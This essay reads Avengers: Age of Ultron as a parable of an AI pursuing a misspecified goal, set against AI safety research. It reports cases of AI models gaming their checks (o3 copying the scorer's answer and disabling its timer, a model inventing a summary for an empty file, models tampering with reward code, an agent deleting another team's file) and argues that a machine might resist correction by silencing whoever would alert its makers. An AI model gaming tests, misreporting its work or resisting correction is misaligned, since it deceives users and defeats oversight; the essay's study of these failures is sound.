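# Avengers: Age of Ultron as a story about an AI given the wrong goal

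## What happens in the film, and what is a misspecified goal?

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* is a 2015 American superhero film from Marvel Studios, written and directed by Joss Whedon. It is the second film about the Avengers, a team of heroes from Marvel's comic books. It grossed more than $1.4 billion worldwide, which made it the fifth-highest-grossing film in history at the time. Its villain is Ultron, an artificial intelligence that two of the heroes create to keep the peace and that sets out to exterminate humanity. The film opened within months of public warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and it invites comparison with a problem that AI researchers were then starting to discuss widely, in which a machine does harm by pursuing the goal its makers gave it. The film also tells an older story, about a creature that hates its maker. The official synopsis, on Disney+'s *Marvel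 Studios' Avengers* (2015) page, combines the two, calling Ultron an "A.I. monster who vows to achieve 'world peace' via mass extinction".

### The story

A few years before the film begins, aliens invaded New York and the Avengers drove them off. Tony Stark, a billionaire inventor who fights in powered armour as Iron Man, still expects another attack. He runs the Iron Legion, a squad of remotely operated robots, and has an unfinished plan, the Ultron program, for an AI that would direct them and guard the whole planet.

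The film opens with the Avengers raiding a laboratory in Sokovia, a fictional country in Eastern Europe, to recover a scepter that the leader of the invasion once carried. Wanda Maximoff, who gained power over other people's minds in experiments with the scepter, gives Stark a vision of his friends dead and a new alien fleet on its way. Back in New York, Stark and his fellow scientist Bruce Banner discover an intelligence inside the scepter's gem. They use it to complete the Ultron program without telling the other Avengers.

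Ultron wakes while they are out of the room. He comes to believe that saving the Earth means eradicating humanity. He appears to destroy Stark's AI assistant, J.A.R.V.I.S., and attacks the Avengers at their headquarters. Then he escapes, builds an army of robots, and recruits Wanda and her twin brother Pietro, who blame Stark's weapons for their parents' deaths. In Seoul he forces a scientist, Helen Cho, to make him a better body out of synthetic tissue, a rare metal and the gem. As he moves into it, Wanda reads his mind and sees that he plans to wipe out humanity, so she and Pietro change sides. The Avengers seize the body. J.A.R.V.I.S. has survived by hiding in the internet, and Stark and Banner load him into the body while the team fights over whether they should. The result is Vision, an android who joins the Avengers.

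Ultron has meanwhile built a machine under Sokovia's capital that lifts a large part of the city into the sky. If it falls from high enough, the impact will wipe out humanity. The Avengers evacuate the residents, Pietro dies shielding a teammate from gunfire, and Stark and the Norse god Thor shatter the landmass before it hits the ground. Vision destroys the last of Ultron's robot bodies.

### What makes a goal misspecified

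Anyone who trains or instructs an AI system has to turn what they want into something a machine can act on, such as a score or a written instruction. Goal misspecification happens when that objective leaves out or distorts what its designers want, so that pursuing it well produces a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the faulty goal as an imperfect proxy for the intended one. Its example is an experiment in which people gave feedback on AI systems' answers. Everyone involved wanted correct answers, but the feedback measured approval, and the systems got better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct without getting better at producing correct ones.

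This is a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. It is easy to confuse with other ways a machine can do harm, especially malice, which is the confusion films encourage most. A malicious agent wants to do harm, while an agent with a misspecified goal may have no view about its victims. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* retells an example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a thought experiment in which an AI is given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great unsolved problems in mathematics. To do so, it tries to convert the solar system into a computer, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

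An AI can also do harm because a malicious person is using it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats misuse as a separate risk from misalignment, since a system that follows a criminal's orders is doing what its user intends. Nobody in the film orders Ultron to kill, so his killing is not a case of misuse.

A misspecified goal also differs from a malfunction. A missile that veers off course has malfunctioned, but if it hits the wrong place because someone entered the wrong coordinates, it has worked as designed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly distinguishes two ways AI systems can fail in unfamiliar situations. They may act incompetently, or they may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. These failures need different remedies. A more accurate model of the world should reduce a system's blunders,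 but if the system's goal is wrong, it also lets the system plan more effectively towards that goal.

A misspecified goal is hardest to distinguish from one that the designers stated well but the system learned wrongly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that do well in training but competently pursue an undesired goal in new situations, even though the specification was correct. The standard example is a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the old spot. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, the reward was right, but the agent had learned "go to the end of the level", which was indistinguishable from the intended goal during training.

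In practice the two failures can occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of AI systems whose training left room for small cheats, such as flattering the user. Occasionally those systems went on to tamper with their own code to change how it calculated their reward. A flaw in the specification allowed the flattery, and the systems then wrongly generalised what they had learned from it to tampering.

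### Where the idea stood in 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these worries to a wide readership. It came out in the summer of 2014, less than a year before the film, but Whedon was already shooting by then, so he can hardly have taken his plot from it. The book is about an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Miles Brundage wrote in a review at the time that long-term AI risk had until then been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, and he judged *Superintelligence* by far the best work on the subject.

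The failure that most resembles Ultron's is what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. Suppose programmers tell an AI to make people smile, thinking of jokes, and the AI finds it more efficient to paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. An essay on Bostrom's book, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, considers the obvious objection that competent programmers would foresee this and forbid it. In Bostrom's example, the programmers rule out direct interference with the facial muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the programmers ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Each amendment rules out one method, and the AI looks for the next most efficient one, which the programmers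 may not have thought of.

Extinction becomes a risk when the AI is powerful. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes from late 2014 on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists the features of the failures he calls malignant. These failures involve human extinction, leave no second try, and presuppose a great deal of success, because only an extremely competent agent could cause them. Most failed AI projects produce a machine that does very little.

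Popular Science suggested that Ultron's plan to save the world by eradicating humanity is what Bostrom might call perverse instantiation. In the same article, Bostrom said that an AI's motivation system must make it pursue the values it has learned about. This was his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to rewire a brain would surely know that its programmers meant jokes. In 2015 his answer was largely an argument from first principles.

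### A case from 2025

When a real AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing the intended task, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. Ten years after the film, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave a well-documented example. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast version of a small program for a graphics chip. A scoring program would compare the output with a known correct answer and time the work.

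The program that o3 wrote searched the scoring program as it ran, found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, and returned it without doing the work itself. It also disabled the mechanism that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The result was scored as correct and almost infinitely fast, but the program was worthless as software.

How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of test tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and occurred in every o3 run on one of those problems. One likely reason is that the model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder.

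The model understood what people wanted. The testers showed o3 one of its own plans ten times and asked whether it fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task they added instructions not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts under each wording. When they presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though the testers concede that o3 may have recognised that this was a pretence. Bostrom had described this gap between knowing what people value and acting on it.

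The o3 case is not a perfectly clean example of misspecification because, as METR points out, o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. It had presumably learned in training that such tricks were rewarded, and kept using them. If so, the misspecified goal lay in the training, where flawed scoring rewarded cheats. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers some support for this. It compares four pairs of openly available models, before and after the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason at length. In every pair, the trained version exploited flawed specifications more often, by between 32% and 170%. In one test, a model had a list of tasks that included summarising an article, but the article's file was empty. The model knew that the checker looked only for an answer in the right format.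 Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the checker's code, and invented a summary.

Newer AI models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, averages agents' cheating rates over 25 scenarios. The rates for models tested in November 2026 include 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one scenario that resembles Ultron's story on a much smaller scale, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model's low rate when working alone may not hold when it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents that rarely cheated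 alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

### Three tests

The definition gives us three questions to ask about any such story or incident. Did somebody give the system a goal? Did that goal leave out or distort something the people who set it wanted? And would pursuing the goal have caused the harm even if the system worked properly and had no ill will?

The agent that cleared the shared store passes all three. It had a goal, the goal did not mention other people's files, and deleting them was a quick way to free up space. The coin-chasing agent fails the second question because its reward left nothing out. The wayward missile fails the third, as would a robot that killed out of hatred, however badly its makers had worded their instructions. The third question is therefore the difficult one for Ultron, because if he hated people, he would want them gone whether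 or not anyone had asked him for peace.

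## How does Ultron get from peace to extinction?

Ultron talks about peace, then about evolution, then about a world in which only metal is alive, and these are not obviously steps in one argument. The usual summary, that Stark told him to bring peace and he worked out that people were the problem, is tidier than what he says on screen.

### What he says, scene by scene

Stark and Banner spend three days trying to turn the intelligence in the scepter's gem into a working program, and fail. They leave J.A.R.V.I.S. to continue while they get ready for a party. Ultron wakes while they are away, and J.A.R.V.I.S. tells him he is a peacekeeping program Stark designed. Ultron asks about his body, learns he has none, and says this feels wrong. He also says he doesn't understand his mission, so he goes looking for it. According to *Attack on Avengers Tower*, on the fan-written Marvel Cinematic Universe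 Wiki, he searches the internet for Stark and finds the Avengers' battles. He replays a recording of Stark telling Banner that the program will mean "peace in our time". Then he takes in the history of human violence, which horrifies him. When J.A.R.V.I.S. tries to alert Stark, Ultron attacks.

It is unclear what Ultron has concluded by then. In the wiki's account, he decides that the Avengers are preventing peace. In the synopsis on another fan site, Marvel Heroes Library's *Avengers*, he decides on the spot that he must extinguish humanity. The film shows a rush of war footage and gives him a few unfinished sentences, which could support either reading.

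A few hours later, Ultron walks in as the party is ending, in the body of a half-built Iron Legion robot. He calls the Avengers killers and says he is on a mission. Natasha Romanoff, a former spy on the team, asks what mission, and he answers with Stark's phrase. After a short fight, he says the Avengers want to protect the world but don't want it to change, and asks, "How is humanity saved if it's not allowed to evolve?" He says the only path to peace is "the Avengers' extinction".

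That threat covers about half a dozen people, and in the same speech Ultron wants to save humanity. When Romanoff recalls that he wanted the team dead, Steve Rogers, who leads it as Captain America, points out that Ultron's word was "extinct." People normally use that word for a species, so it may be a hint of what is coming, but no more than that at this stage.

Ultron next meets the Maximoff twins in a church in Sokovia. He tells them that everyone creates the thing they dread, and that people create children to supplant them. Wanda asks whether he has come to end the Avengers. "I've come to save the world," he says. "But also... yeah." Again he mentions no victims besides the Avengers. Yet in this part of the film he is also trying to get nuclear launch codes, and only J.A.R.V.I.S., hiding in the internet, keeps him out. So he may not have formed his aims in the order he announces them.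 He has good reason to hide any plan for mass killing from the twins, who leave him as soon as they learn of it.

In Seoul, Wanda reads Ultron's mind, and she and Pietro learn that he plans to wipe out humanity. She protests that everyone will be dead in his better world. Ultron replies that the human race will have every opportunity to improve. Pietro asks what happens if it doesn't, and Ultron says, "Ask Noah." He then talks about past mass extinctions and says that when the Earth starts to settle, God throws a stone at it.

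Sources disagree about the tense of this line. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Avengers* entry has Ultron say that humanity "had every opportunity", which would mean that its chance is over. Shmoop's study guide to the character, *Ultron (James Spader)*, has "will have", and Pietro's question only makes sense as a reply to that. The difference matters because with "will have", Ultron's plan leaves survivors, as the Flood did.

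The Avengers then take the body he wanted, and he captures Romanoff. He tells her that he thinks a lot about meteors and their purity, and imagines "the world made clean for the new man to rebuild". He says that he was meant to be new and beautiful, and that people would have looked at the sky and seen mercy. Now, he says, they will look up in horror because of the Avengers. In the Sokovian church, Stark reminds Ultron that the mission was to protect people. Ultron answers that he has gone beyond the mission and is free, then reveals the machine that will lift the city. In his last big speech, once the city is in the air, he promises that when the dust settles, "the only thing living in this world" will be metal.

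### Does one goal explain all of it?

The goal of peace explains where Ultron starts and, at a stretch, where he ends up, since a planet of robots under a single mind would have no wars. It does not explain what he says in Seoul. His reference to Noah implies survivors, because Noah's family lived to repopulate the Earth, and the "new man" also requires somebody to be left. An AI that wanted peace and had decided that people were the obstacle would have no reason to spare any of them.

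Evolution explains Ultron's behavior better. He brings it up at the party, in the same speech as peace, and it accounts for Noah and the meteors. It can even account for the metal, if he came to believe that he was the next stage of life. But nobody asked him for evolution, since Stark wanted a guard. If this was Ultron's goal all along, he either woke up with it or acquired it in his first minutes online, and Stark's choice of words had little to do with it. The goal is also so vague that it would fit almost anything he did. PopMatters' *Deconstructing the Avengers* points out that he never says much about the better world he is trying to build.

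Ultron may not have a fixed goal. Christianity Today (2015) described him as starting with a vendetta against the Avengers and then developing a god complex. An entry on TV Tropes, a fan wiki about storytelling conventions, has him saving the world by destroying humanity, or making it evolve by destroying it, "or something like that". The entry is flippant, but it probably matches the dialogue most closely.

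It is also doubtful that anyone gave Ultron a goal. On screen, Stark never gets as far as writing one down. He said "peace in our time" to win Banner over, and Ultron found the phrase in a recording. J.A.R.V.I.S. told Ultron what he was for, but gave him no orders. Ultron woke before anyone expected him to, while Stark and Banner were away, and worked out his job from old records.

This weakens the case for misspecification without ruling it out. The program did have a purpose, but Ultron had only short descriptions of it, which left out what Stark took for granted, such as people being there to enjoy the peace. A system that infers its goal from its makers' passing remarks can go wrong in much the same way as one with a badly written objective, because both leave out part of what the makers meant. But Ultron departs even from the literal phrase, since "our time" implies that the people it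 refers to are still alive.

### A worked example

A request for peace could lead to extinction without any hatred. In an invented example, a designer asks a machine to minimize the average number of wars per year over the next 1,000 years. If the machine does nothing, there will be 10 wars a year. If it polices the world with robots, there will be 2. If it exterminates humanity, the only war will be the one it fights against us, for an average of 0.001 a year.

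| Plan | Wars in 1,000 years | Wars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 10 |
| Police the world with robots | 2,000 | 2 |
| Prevent all births, and police until the last person dies | 200 | 0.2 |
| Confine everyone | 3 | 0.003 |
| Exterminate humanity | 1 | 0.001 |

Extermination scores 2,000 times better than policing on the machine's objective. The machine has made no mistake and has no malice. Its designer wanted fewer wars because wars kill people and wreck their lives, but the objective covers only the wars themselves.

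Suppose the designer notices this in time and forbids the machine to kill. The best plan is now the one that used to be second best, which is to lock everyone up separately. If that takes three bloodless wars, the average is 0.003 wars a year. If the designer forbids confinement too, the machine can obey both bans by preventing all births and policing people until the last one dies of old age. If that takes a century, there will be 200 wars in that time and none in the next nine centuries, for an average of 0.2 a year. That is still ten times better than policing alone.

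Instead of listing bans, the designer might penalize the machine for every human death. But at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, well over 100 billion people would die in the next 1,000 years under robot policing, most of them peacefully. Extermination involves only about 8 billion deaths, so the penalty makes it score even better. The designer can fix that by counting only the deaths the machine causes, but then the machine can return to the plan to prevent births.

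Patching the objective is hard because it measures only the number of wars, so the machine loses nothing by sacrificing anything else people care about. Each patch protects one of those things, and the best remaining plan tends to sacrifice another. To be safe, the designer would have to list everything that matters and decide how many wars each item is worth. The programmers in Bostrom's example had the same problem when they tried to make people smile.

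Patching the objective later may not work either. Suppose the designer would respond to the extermination plan by changing the objective so that the machine chose policing instead. Judged by the machine's current objective, that change would be worse because it would allow 1,999 more wars. The machine therefore has a reason to prevent the change, starting by stopping whoever is about to raise the alarm.

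### Reading Ultron as a machine with a misspecified goal

This would explain why Ultron attacks J.A.R.V.I.S., who is about to call Stark. Rogers gives roughly the same explanation, saying that J.A.R.V.I.S. would have shut Ultron down. Ultron also says at the party that killing J.A.R.V.I.S. would not have been his first choice. He stops one of his robots from hurting Helen Cho because he needs her to make his body. When he and the twins raid laboratories around the world, only those who fight back die. These details suggest that Ultron cares about people only when they are useful or in his way.

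Stark's original pitch also leads toward extinction. He asks Banner to imagine a planet that aliens cannot attack, and Banner replies that the only people threatening it would then be people. An AI protecting that planet would have only humans left to treat as a threat. The studio's synopsis on Disney+ likewise presents extinction as the route to "world peace".

But a machine that wanted the fewest wars would reject the plan Ultron describes in Seoul, including the new man, because the survivors could fight again. If they rebuilt in peace for 500 years and then fought just one war a year, the average would be about 0.5 wars a year, some 500 times higher than if Ultron killed everyone.

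His method, an artificial meteor, is also odd. He tells Romanoff he chose it because meteors are pure. TV Tropes' fan-written page on the film, *Avengers*, calculates that the rock is about a kilometre wide and falls from about 18,000 feet, so it would hit the ground with millions of times less energy than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The page allows that it would have hit harder if the Avengers had not forced him to drop it early. Superhero films are careless about physics, so this shouldn't count for much, but his fondness for meteors is in the script, and it has nothing to do with preventing wars. His claim to have gone beyond the mission is a bigger problem for the wrong-goal reading, because an AI with a misspecified goal keeps pursuing that goal.

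### Reading him as a corrupt alien mind

Stark's phrase matters much less if Ultron had a purpose before he heard it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the AI from the scepter as having "a mission of its own", to save the planet, and adds drily that in Marvel's films this means destroying it. Marvel Heroes Library goes further and calls Ultron "sentient Chitauri software", after the aliens who invaded New York.

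Some details in the film support this. The scepter came from an enemy. Stark and Banner could not get the program to work, and it came to life when neither of them was in the room. Ultron also asks about a body before he has looked into his mission, which is strange for new defence software. TV Tropes suggests that his real motive may be resentment of his creators for trapping the gem's intelligence in an unnatural form.

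If that is right, Stark still failed at alignment, because he built a global defence around a mind whose goals he had not checked. Wording his request better would not have prevented that failure.

But nobody in the film says what the gem's intelligence wants, and Ultron never mentions an alien purpose. Everything he quotes comes from Earth. PopMatters finds the Gospels, Nietzsche, T. S. Eliot, the *Battle Hymn of the Republic* and Disney's *Pinocchio* in his dialogue. Vision has the same gem in his forehead, yet he defends humanity. And if Ultron had arrived with a mission, he would have had little reason to search Stark's recordings for one.

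### Reading him as a resentful child

Stark provokes Ultron more than anyone else. One of the first things Ultron asks J.A.R.V.I.S. is why he calls Stark "sir". Later, while buying a rare metal from the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue, Ultron happens to use an expression that Klaue has heard from Stark. When Klaue concludes that Ultron must be one of Stark's creations, Ultron shouts that Stark is nothing, cuts off Klaue's arm, and apologises. Stark calls Ultron "Junior", and Vision tells Stark that Ultron hates him the most. Rogers thinks Ultron's attack on J.A.R.V.I.S. made strategic sense, but Banner replies that Ultron could have absorbed J.A.R.V.I.S. instead, and that the attack was rage, not strategy.

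Marvel itself encourages this view. Its profile of the character, *Ultron*, says that he hates humanity and came partly from Stark's own brain patterns. In 2026 the Disney+ series *VisionQuest* brought him back. The A.V. Club's review of the seventh episode, *An emotional VisionQuest journeys to the center of the synthezoid*, summed up the studio's AIs as "all fathers and sons who hate each other". In the finale, according to Mathai (2026) in *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started In Avengers*, the apparent murder of Ultron's lover sets him against humanity. That motive is melodramatic and has nothing to do with anyone's instructions. But different writers made the series eleven years after the film, so it shows what became of the character and can't establish what he wanted in 2015.

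Some critics disliked this side of Ultron. The blogger Shamus (2015), in *The Avengers*, complained that science fiction projects human desires onto AI, producing robots with "daddy issues" and bad tempers. He thought Ultron was worse than his predecessors.

PopMatters has a good objection to the idea that Ultron is rebelling against control. He sings about having no strings, but he criticizes the Avengers for their limitations and their fear of change, and he rarely says he wants freedom. He also doesn't hate everyone. He is fond of the twins, and near the end he urges Wanda to leave the falling city because she will die if she stays.

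Hatred of Stark explains whom Ultron attacks first and why he loses his temper with Klaue, but not why several billion strangers have to die. The film uses peace and evolution to explain that. A misspecified goal explains why a peacekeeper might turn on the people he was supposed to protect, but it leaves most of Ultron's personality unexplained. The alien mind adds least to the explanation, because nothing he does requires it.

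It is unclear whether Ultron would have done the same harm without ill will, although the machine in the worked example would have. If Ultron had felt no resentment, he might still have killed everyone for the sake of peace, but he would have had no reason to plan for survivors and probably none to announce himself at the Avengers' party.

### Does he get it from Stark?

After Seoul, Rogers assumes that Stark will deal with the body they have captured. Wanda doubts it. She tells Rogers that Ultron "can't tell the difference between saving the world and destroying it" and asks where he thinks Ultron gets that.

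Ultron seems to know how other people would describe his plan. He hides it from the twins, and when Wanda accuses him of wanting everyone dead, he gets defensive and changes the subject to improvement. They disagree about what is worth saving. Wanda wants to save the people in the world, while Ultron wants to save something closer to the planet, or the future of life, which could continue without most of them. He has the wrong values, and understanding hers better would not have changed his mind. The o3 model showed the same gap between knowing what people want and acting on it, on a small scale, when it cheated in METR's tests.

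The second part is more convincing, up to a point. If Ultron's mind came partly from Stark's brain patterns, as Marvel says, we should expect some likeness, and Ultron does have Stark's jokes and turns of phrase. Both also decide for everyone what safety requires. When Stark describes his suit of armour around the world, Banner says it sounds like a cold world, and Stark answers that he has seen colder. He is willing to give up a lot for security without asking the people who would have to live under it.

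But Stark wants those people alive. Ultron gets the habit of deciding for others from him, but comes up with extinction himself. Wanda is also a biased witness, given her grudge against Stark. She is right that he will not destroy the body, but he uses it to make Vision, who helps save the world.

### The episode in which he wins

Marvel also told the story with a different ending in "What If... Ultron Won?", a September 2021 episode of *What If...?*, an animated series in which each episode changes something in the films. Ultron gets the body that becomes Vision in the film, kills Stark and most of the Avengers, and launches nuclear missiles around the world. He says "At last, peace" when he sees the result.

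It lasts only until the warlord Thanos arrives to collect the gem, which is one of six Infinity Stones. Ultron cuts him in half and takes the other five. They make him aware of life across the universe, so he builds an army and destroys most of it. With his mission complete, he drifts without a purpose until he hears the Watcher, the being who narrates the series, and realises that there are other universes to attack.

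The episode weakens the reading of Ultron as a resentful child. Stark is dead near the beginning, and a grudge against him cannot explain why Ultron destroys planets where nobody has heard of him. In the film, Ultron tells Romanoff that the Avengers turned his mercy into horror by taking his body. The episode undermines this claim, because he keeps the body and fires the missiles anyway. The alien mind reading is also hard to defend if the gem was carrying out a plan of Thanos's, since Ultron kills Thanos almost as soon as they meet.

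A misspecified goal fits much better. "Peace" doesn't specify where or for whom, and the machine in the worked example would also have a reason to leave Earth if it had to count wars on every inhabited planet. Ultron's talk of evolution no longer matters much, and his robots hunt the survivors instead of leaving them to rebuild. Only his emptiness when he has finished doesn't fit, because a machine with a perfect score would not need a new purpose. In that respect he is still a person with a mission rather than an optimiser.

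Matthew Chauncey wrote the episode six years after Whedon's film, so it isn't evidence of what the film's Ultron wanted. It does show how much of the film's confusion comes from Stark. Chauncey kills Stark off early, which leaves an AI that pursues peace everywhere because nobody told it where to stop.

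## Did the filmmakers mean Ultron to be a machine with the wrong goal?

The filmmakers mostly did not mean Ultron to be a machine with the wrong goal. For two years, Joss Whedon told magazines that he was writing Ultron as an angry and damaged child. But Ultron was already angry in the comics, and Whedon also gave him a job to do, which the original comics had not.

### The Ultron of 1968

Writer Roy Thomas and artist John Buscema created Ultron for Marvel's *The Avengers* comic in the summer of 1968. He first appears as the Crimson Cowl, a hooded figure who leads a gang of villains, and an issue later he turns out to be a robot. Hank Pym, a scientist and founding Avenger also known as Ant-Man, built the robot and modelled it on his own brain patterns. It gradually becomes intelligent, rebels, brainwashes Pym into forgetting that he built it, and upgrades itself several times. Thomas based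 Ultron's look on an obscure robot villain from a *Captain Video* comic, whose malicious smile he liked.

Ultron's origin in the comics doesn't involve a badly worded instruction. Pym doesn't ask for peace, and Ultron doesn't claim to be bringing it. ICv2, a trade news site, wrote in 2013 that the comic's Ultron has "a serious Oedipal complex". In issues after the origin story, he also tries to destroy humanity. So both his hatred of his father and his plan to wipe out humanity were in the comics decades before Whedon's film.

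The film's title comes from a different comic, a 2013 series by Brian Michael Bendis in which Ultron has conquered the Earth and two heroes travel back in time to kill Pym before he can build Ultron. That July, Whedon said that he was not adapting it and that his Ultron would come from the Avengers film audiences already knew, MTV reported. He could hardly have adapted it anyway, because Fox owned the film rights to many of its main characters, as JoBlo's *Joss Whedon dishes more on The Avengers sequel* pointed out. In the comic, the heroes eventually win by having Pym hide a back door in Ultron's program as he builds it, a precaution the film leaves out.

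### Why Stark and Banner built him

Many fans were unhappy about losing Pym. Whedon explained the decision in an interview with Empire magazine, which *Joss Whedon Explains Why Hank Pym Isn't In Avengers* dates to April 2014. The director Edgar Wright was already developing an Ant-Man film and had Pym first, and Whedon also thought a third scientist would be one too many. ScreenCrush's *'Avengers 2' Director Joss Whedon Explains Why You Won't See Ant-Man* quotes him as saying that Ultron had to be "the brainchild of the Avengers". Stark was the obvious creator. Banner seems more careful, but he had once tested gamma radiation on himself, with terrible results. Whedon said both men rush into things and then apologise to the world. He wanted to make Ultron "their responsibility without just making it their fault".

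That is a fair description of somebody who gives an AI a misspecified goal. He wants something good, leaves part of it unsaid, and is responsible for a result he didn't intend. The peacekeeping program gives Stark a decent reason to build a dangerous machine. But Whedon seems to have arrived at this by thinking about Stark's character, not by trying to explain how machines handle instructions.

### What Whedon said about Ultron

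In 2013 Joss Whedon told Entertainment Weekly that Ultron has "got pain", and that it would not come out as "standard robot stuff". He loved the character for being so angry, according to James White's *Joss Whedon Talks Ultron In The Avengers Sequel*. After casting James Spader that year, he said "Ultron is not Hal", a line JoBlo's *Joss Whedon comments on the casting of James Spader* took from a Marvel web show. He was praising Spader's voice, which he found calm but also human and funny. HAL is the soft-spoken computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel it does so because its orders conflict, so it would have been a good model for a story about faulty instructions, but Whedon's remark is only weak evidence that he was rejecting that kind of story.

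The following spring, Whedon told Empire that Ultron is "not a creature of logic" but a robot who is "genuinely disturbed", as Phil de Semlyen reported in *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*. He told SFX magazine that the idea of an angry robot had led him to write one who is "completely irrational", who can talk like the logical robots of other films and then has "hissy fits". In the same interview, relayed in ComicBook.com's *Joss Whedon: Ultron Has "A Real Beef" With The Avengers*, he said that he sometimes gave Spader non sequiturs, and that Spader had remarked on having to produce emotions that nothing in the scene had caused.

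Some of the gaps in Ultron's reasoning are therefore deliberate. It is hard to work out his exact objective from what he says about Noah and meteors, because Whedon wrote some of those lines as non sequiturs.

Whedon made the Frankenstein remark in a December 2014 Entertainment Weekly piece on the coming year's AI films. "It's our new Frankenstein myth," he said. In his description, we make something in our own image and it turns on us, in pain, asking why we made it and wanting to "kill Daddy". The fan writer DCMarvelFreshman (2014) repeated the quotation in *Joss Whedon Comments On Artificial Intelligence Aspect Of AVENGERS*. Whedon also mentioned Ray Bradbury's "The Small Assassin", which MovieWeb summarises as the story of a baby who kills his parents. He said he couldn't remember another AI film whose robot was "bonkers", knew 3,000 years of history and was a pouty teenager.

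One interview, however, supports the wrong-goal reading. In July 2014 Whedon told Entertainment Weekly that Ultron "sees the big picture" and decides that making everything better will take radical change, which will be violent and appalling. Ultron was not a villain who just wants to rule, Whedon said. "He's on a mission," as GamesRadar's *New images and plot details from Avengers* quoted him. "He wants to save us." The magazine's account of the plot was even closer to a misspecified goal. According to JoBlo's *More details surface on the origins of Ultron*, which retold that account, Stark builds Ultron to head the Iron Legion, and Ultron concludes that the key to peace is destroying humanity.

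So Whedon did have a mission in mind for Ultron. That is consistent with Ultron being unstable. A month earlier he had told reporters on the set that he wanted audiences to feel Ultron "will never understand that he's not the hero", according to SlashFilm's *Joss Whedon Initially Didn't Want To Return For 'Avengers*. He hoped they would at least understand Ultron's pain, even if they disagreed with him. The mission is probably how Ultron explains himself, while Whedon's own explanation of him is the pain. Whedon mentioned the mission in one of these interviews, and the anger or the pain in most of the others.

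### Which part of Frankenstein?

In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein gives his creature no task, so its murders don't come from a badly worded request. It turns to murder after Victor runs away from it in disgust and everyone else it meets rejects it. Whedon had this part of the story in mind when he talked about killing Daddy, and it offers an alternative to the wrong-goal reading.

But *Frankenstein* is also about a clever man who doesn't think about what happens after his experiment works. This description fits Stark and is compatible with a misspecified goal. Whedon took up this part of the story when a reporter on the set asked about Stark as a Dr. Frankenstein. He said the Marvel universe has a lot of Frankensteins. Some mean well and some don't, but all of them believe they have hit on a great idea, and it is "usually a very bad one".

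Den of Geek's *Ultron and the meaning of robots and AI in modern sci-fi movies* describes the Frankenstein plot more loosely, as the creation of a life form that behaves in a way its maker did not anticipate. Apart from the word "life", that description would also fit o3's behavior in METR's tests. So a critic can call *Age of Ultron* a Frankenstein story without having decided whether Ultron's problem is his feelings or his goal.

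### Spader's child and Downey's bouncer

Spader largely agreed with his director. He told Total Film in October 2014 that Ultron is psychopathic and "a very powerful, smart child" (GamesRadar, *James Spader discusses playing Ultron in Avengers 2*). In his fuller account, in The Movie Bit's *James Spader Age Of Ultron Interview* (2015), Spader said that Ultron has only just been born but knows the history of mankind. He has "ungoverned access" to everything on the internet, but cannot harness what he has. He sees Stark as the personification of what is wrong with the world, and the Avengers as a sign of civilisation's decline.

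Spader's version is closer to an engineering complaint than anything Whedon said, because it is about power without limits. But a lack of limits is a different fault from a wrong goal. If Stark had kept Ultron off the internet, a bad objective would have done less damage, but the objective itself would have been no better. Spader hardly mentions the objective. He describes an Ultron who dislikes what he sees, and nobody has set limits on what he can do about it.

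Robert Downey Jr., who plays Stark, explained in an interview on the set in June 2014 that Stark has built suit after suit without curing his fear of another invasion. Stark now wants to arrange things "so that there's no problem to begin with", with a "bouncer" for the planet (SlashFilm, *Robert Downey Jr. Says 'Avengers 2' Won't Fall Into The Third Act*). In a later interview, Downey called the plan a "post-Reagan-era, Star-Wars-type notion" (The Movie Bit, *Robert Downey Jr. Age Of Ultron Interview*, 2015), referring to the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983, which critics nicknamed Star Wars.

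Downey's bouncer comparison suits the film, perhaps better than he intended. A club owner who asks for a night with no trouble wants a room full of people enjoying themselves, but the bouncer can guarantee no trouble by throwing everybody out. Downey made roughly this joke when he said that Ultron looks for what is wrong and finds that "it's y'all".

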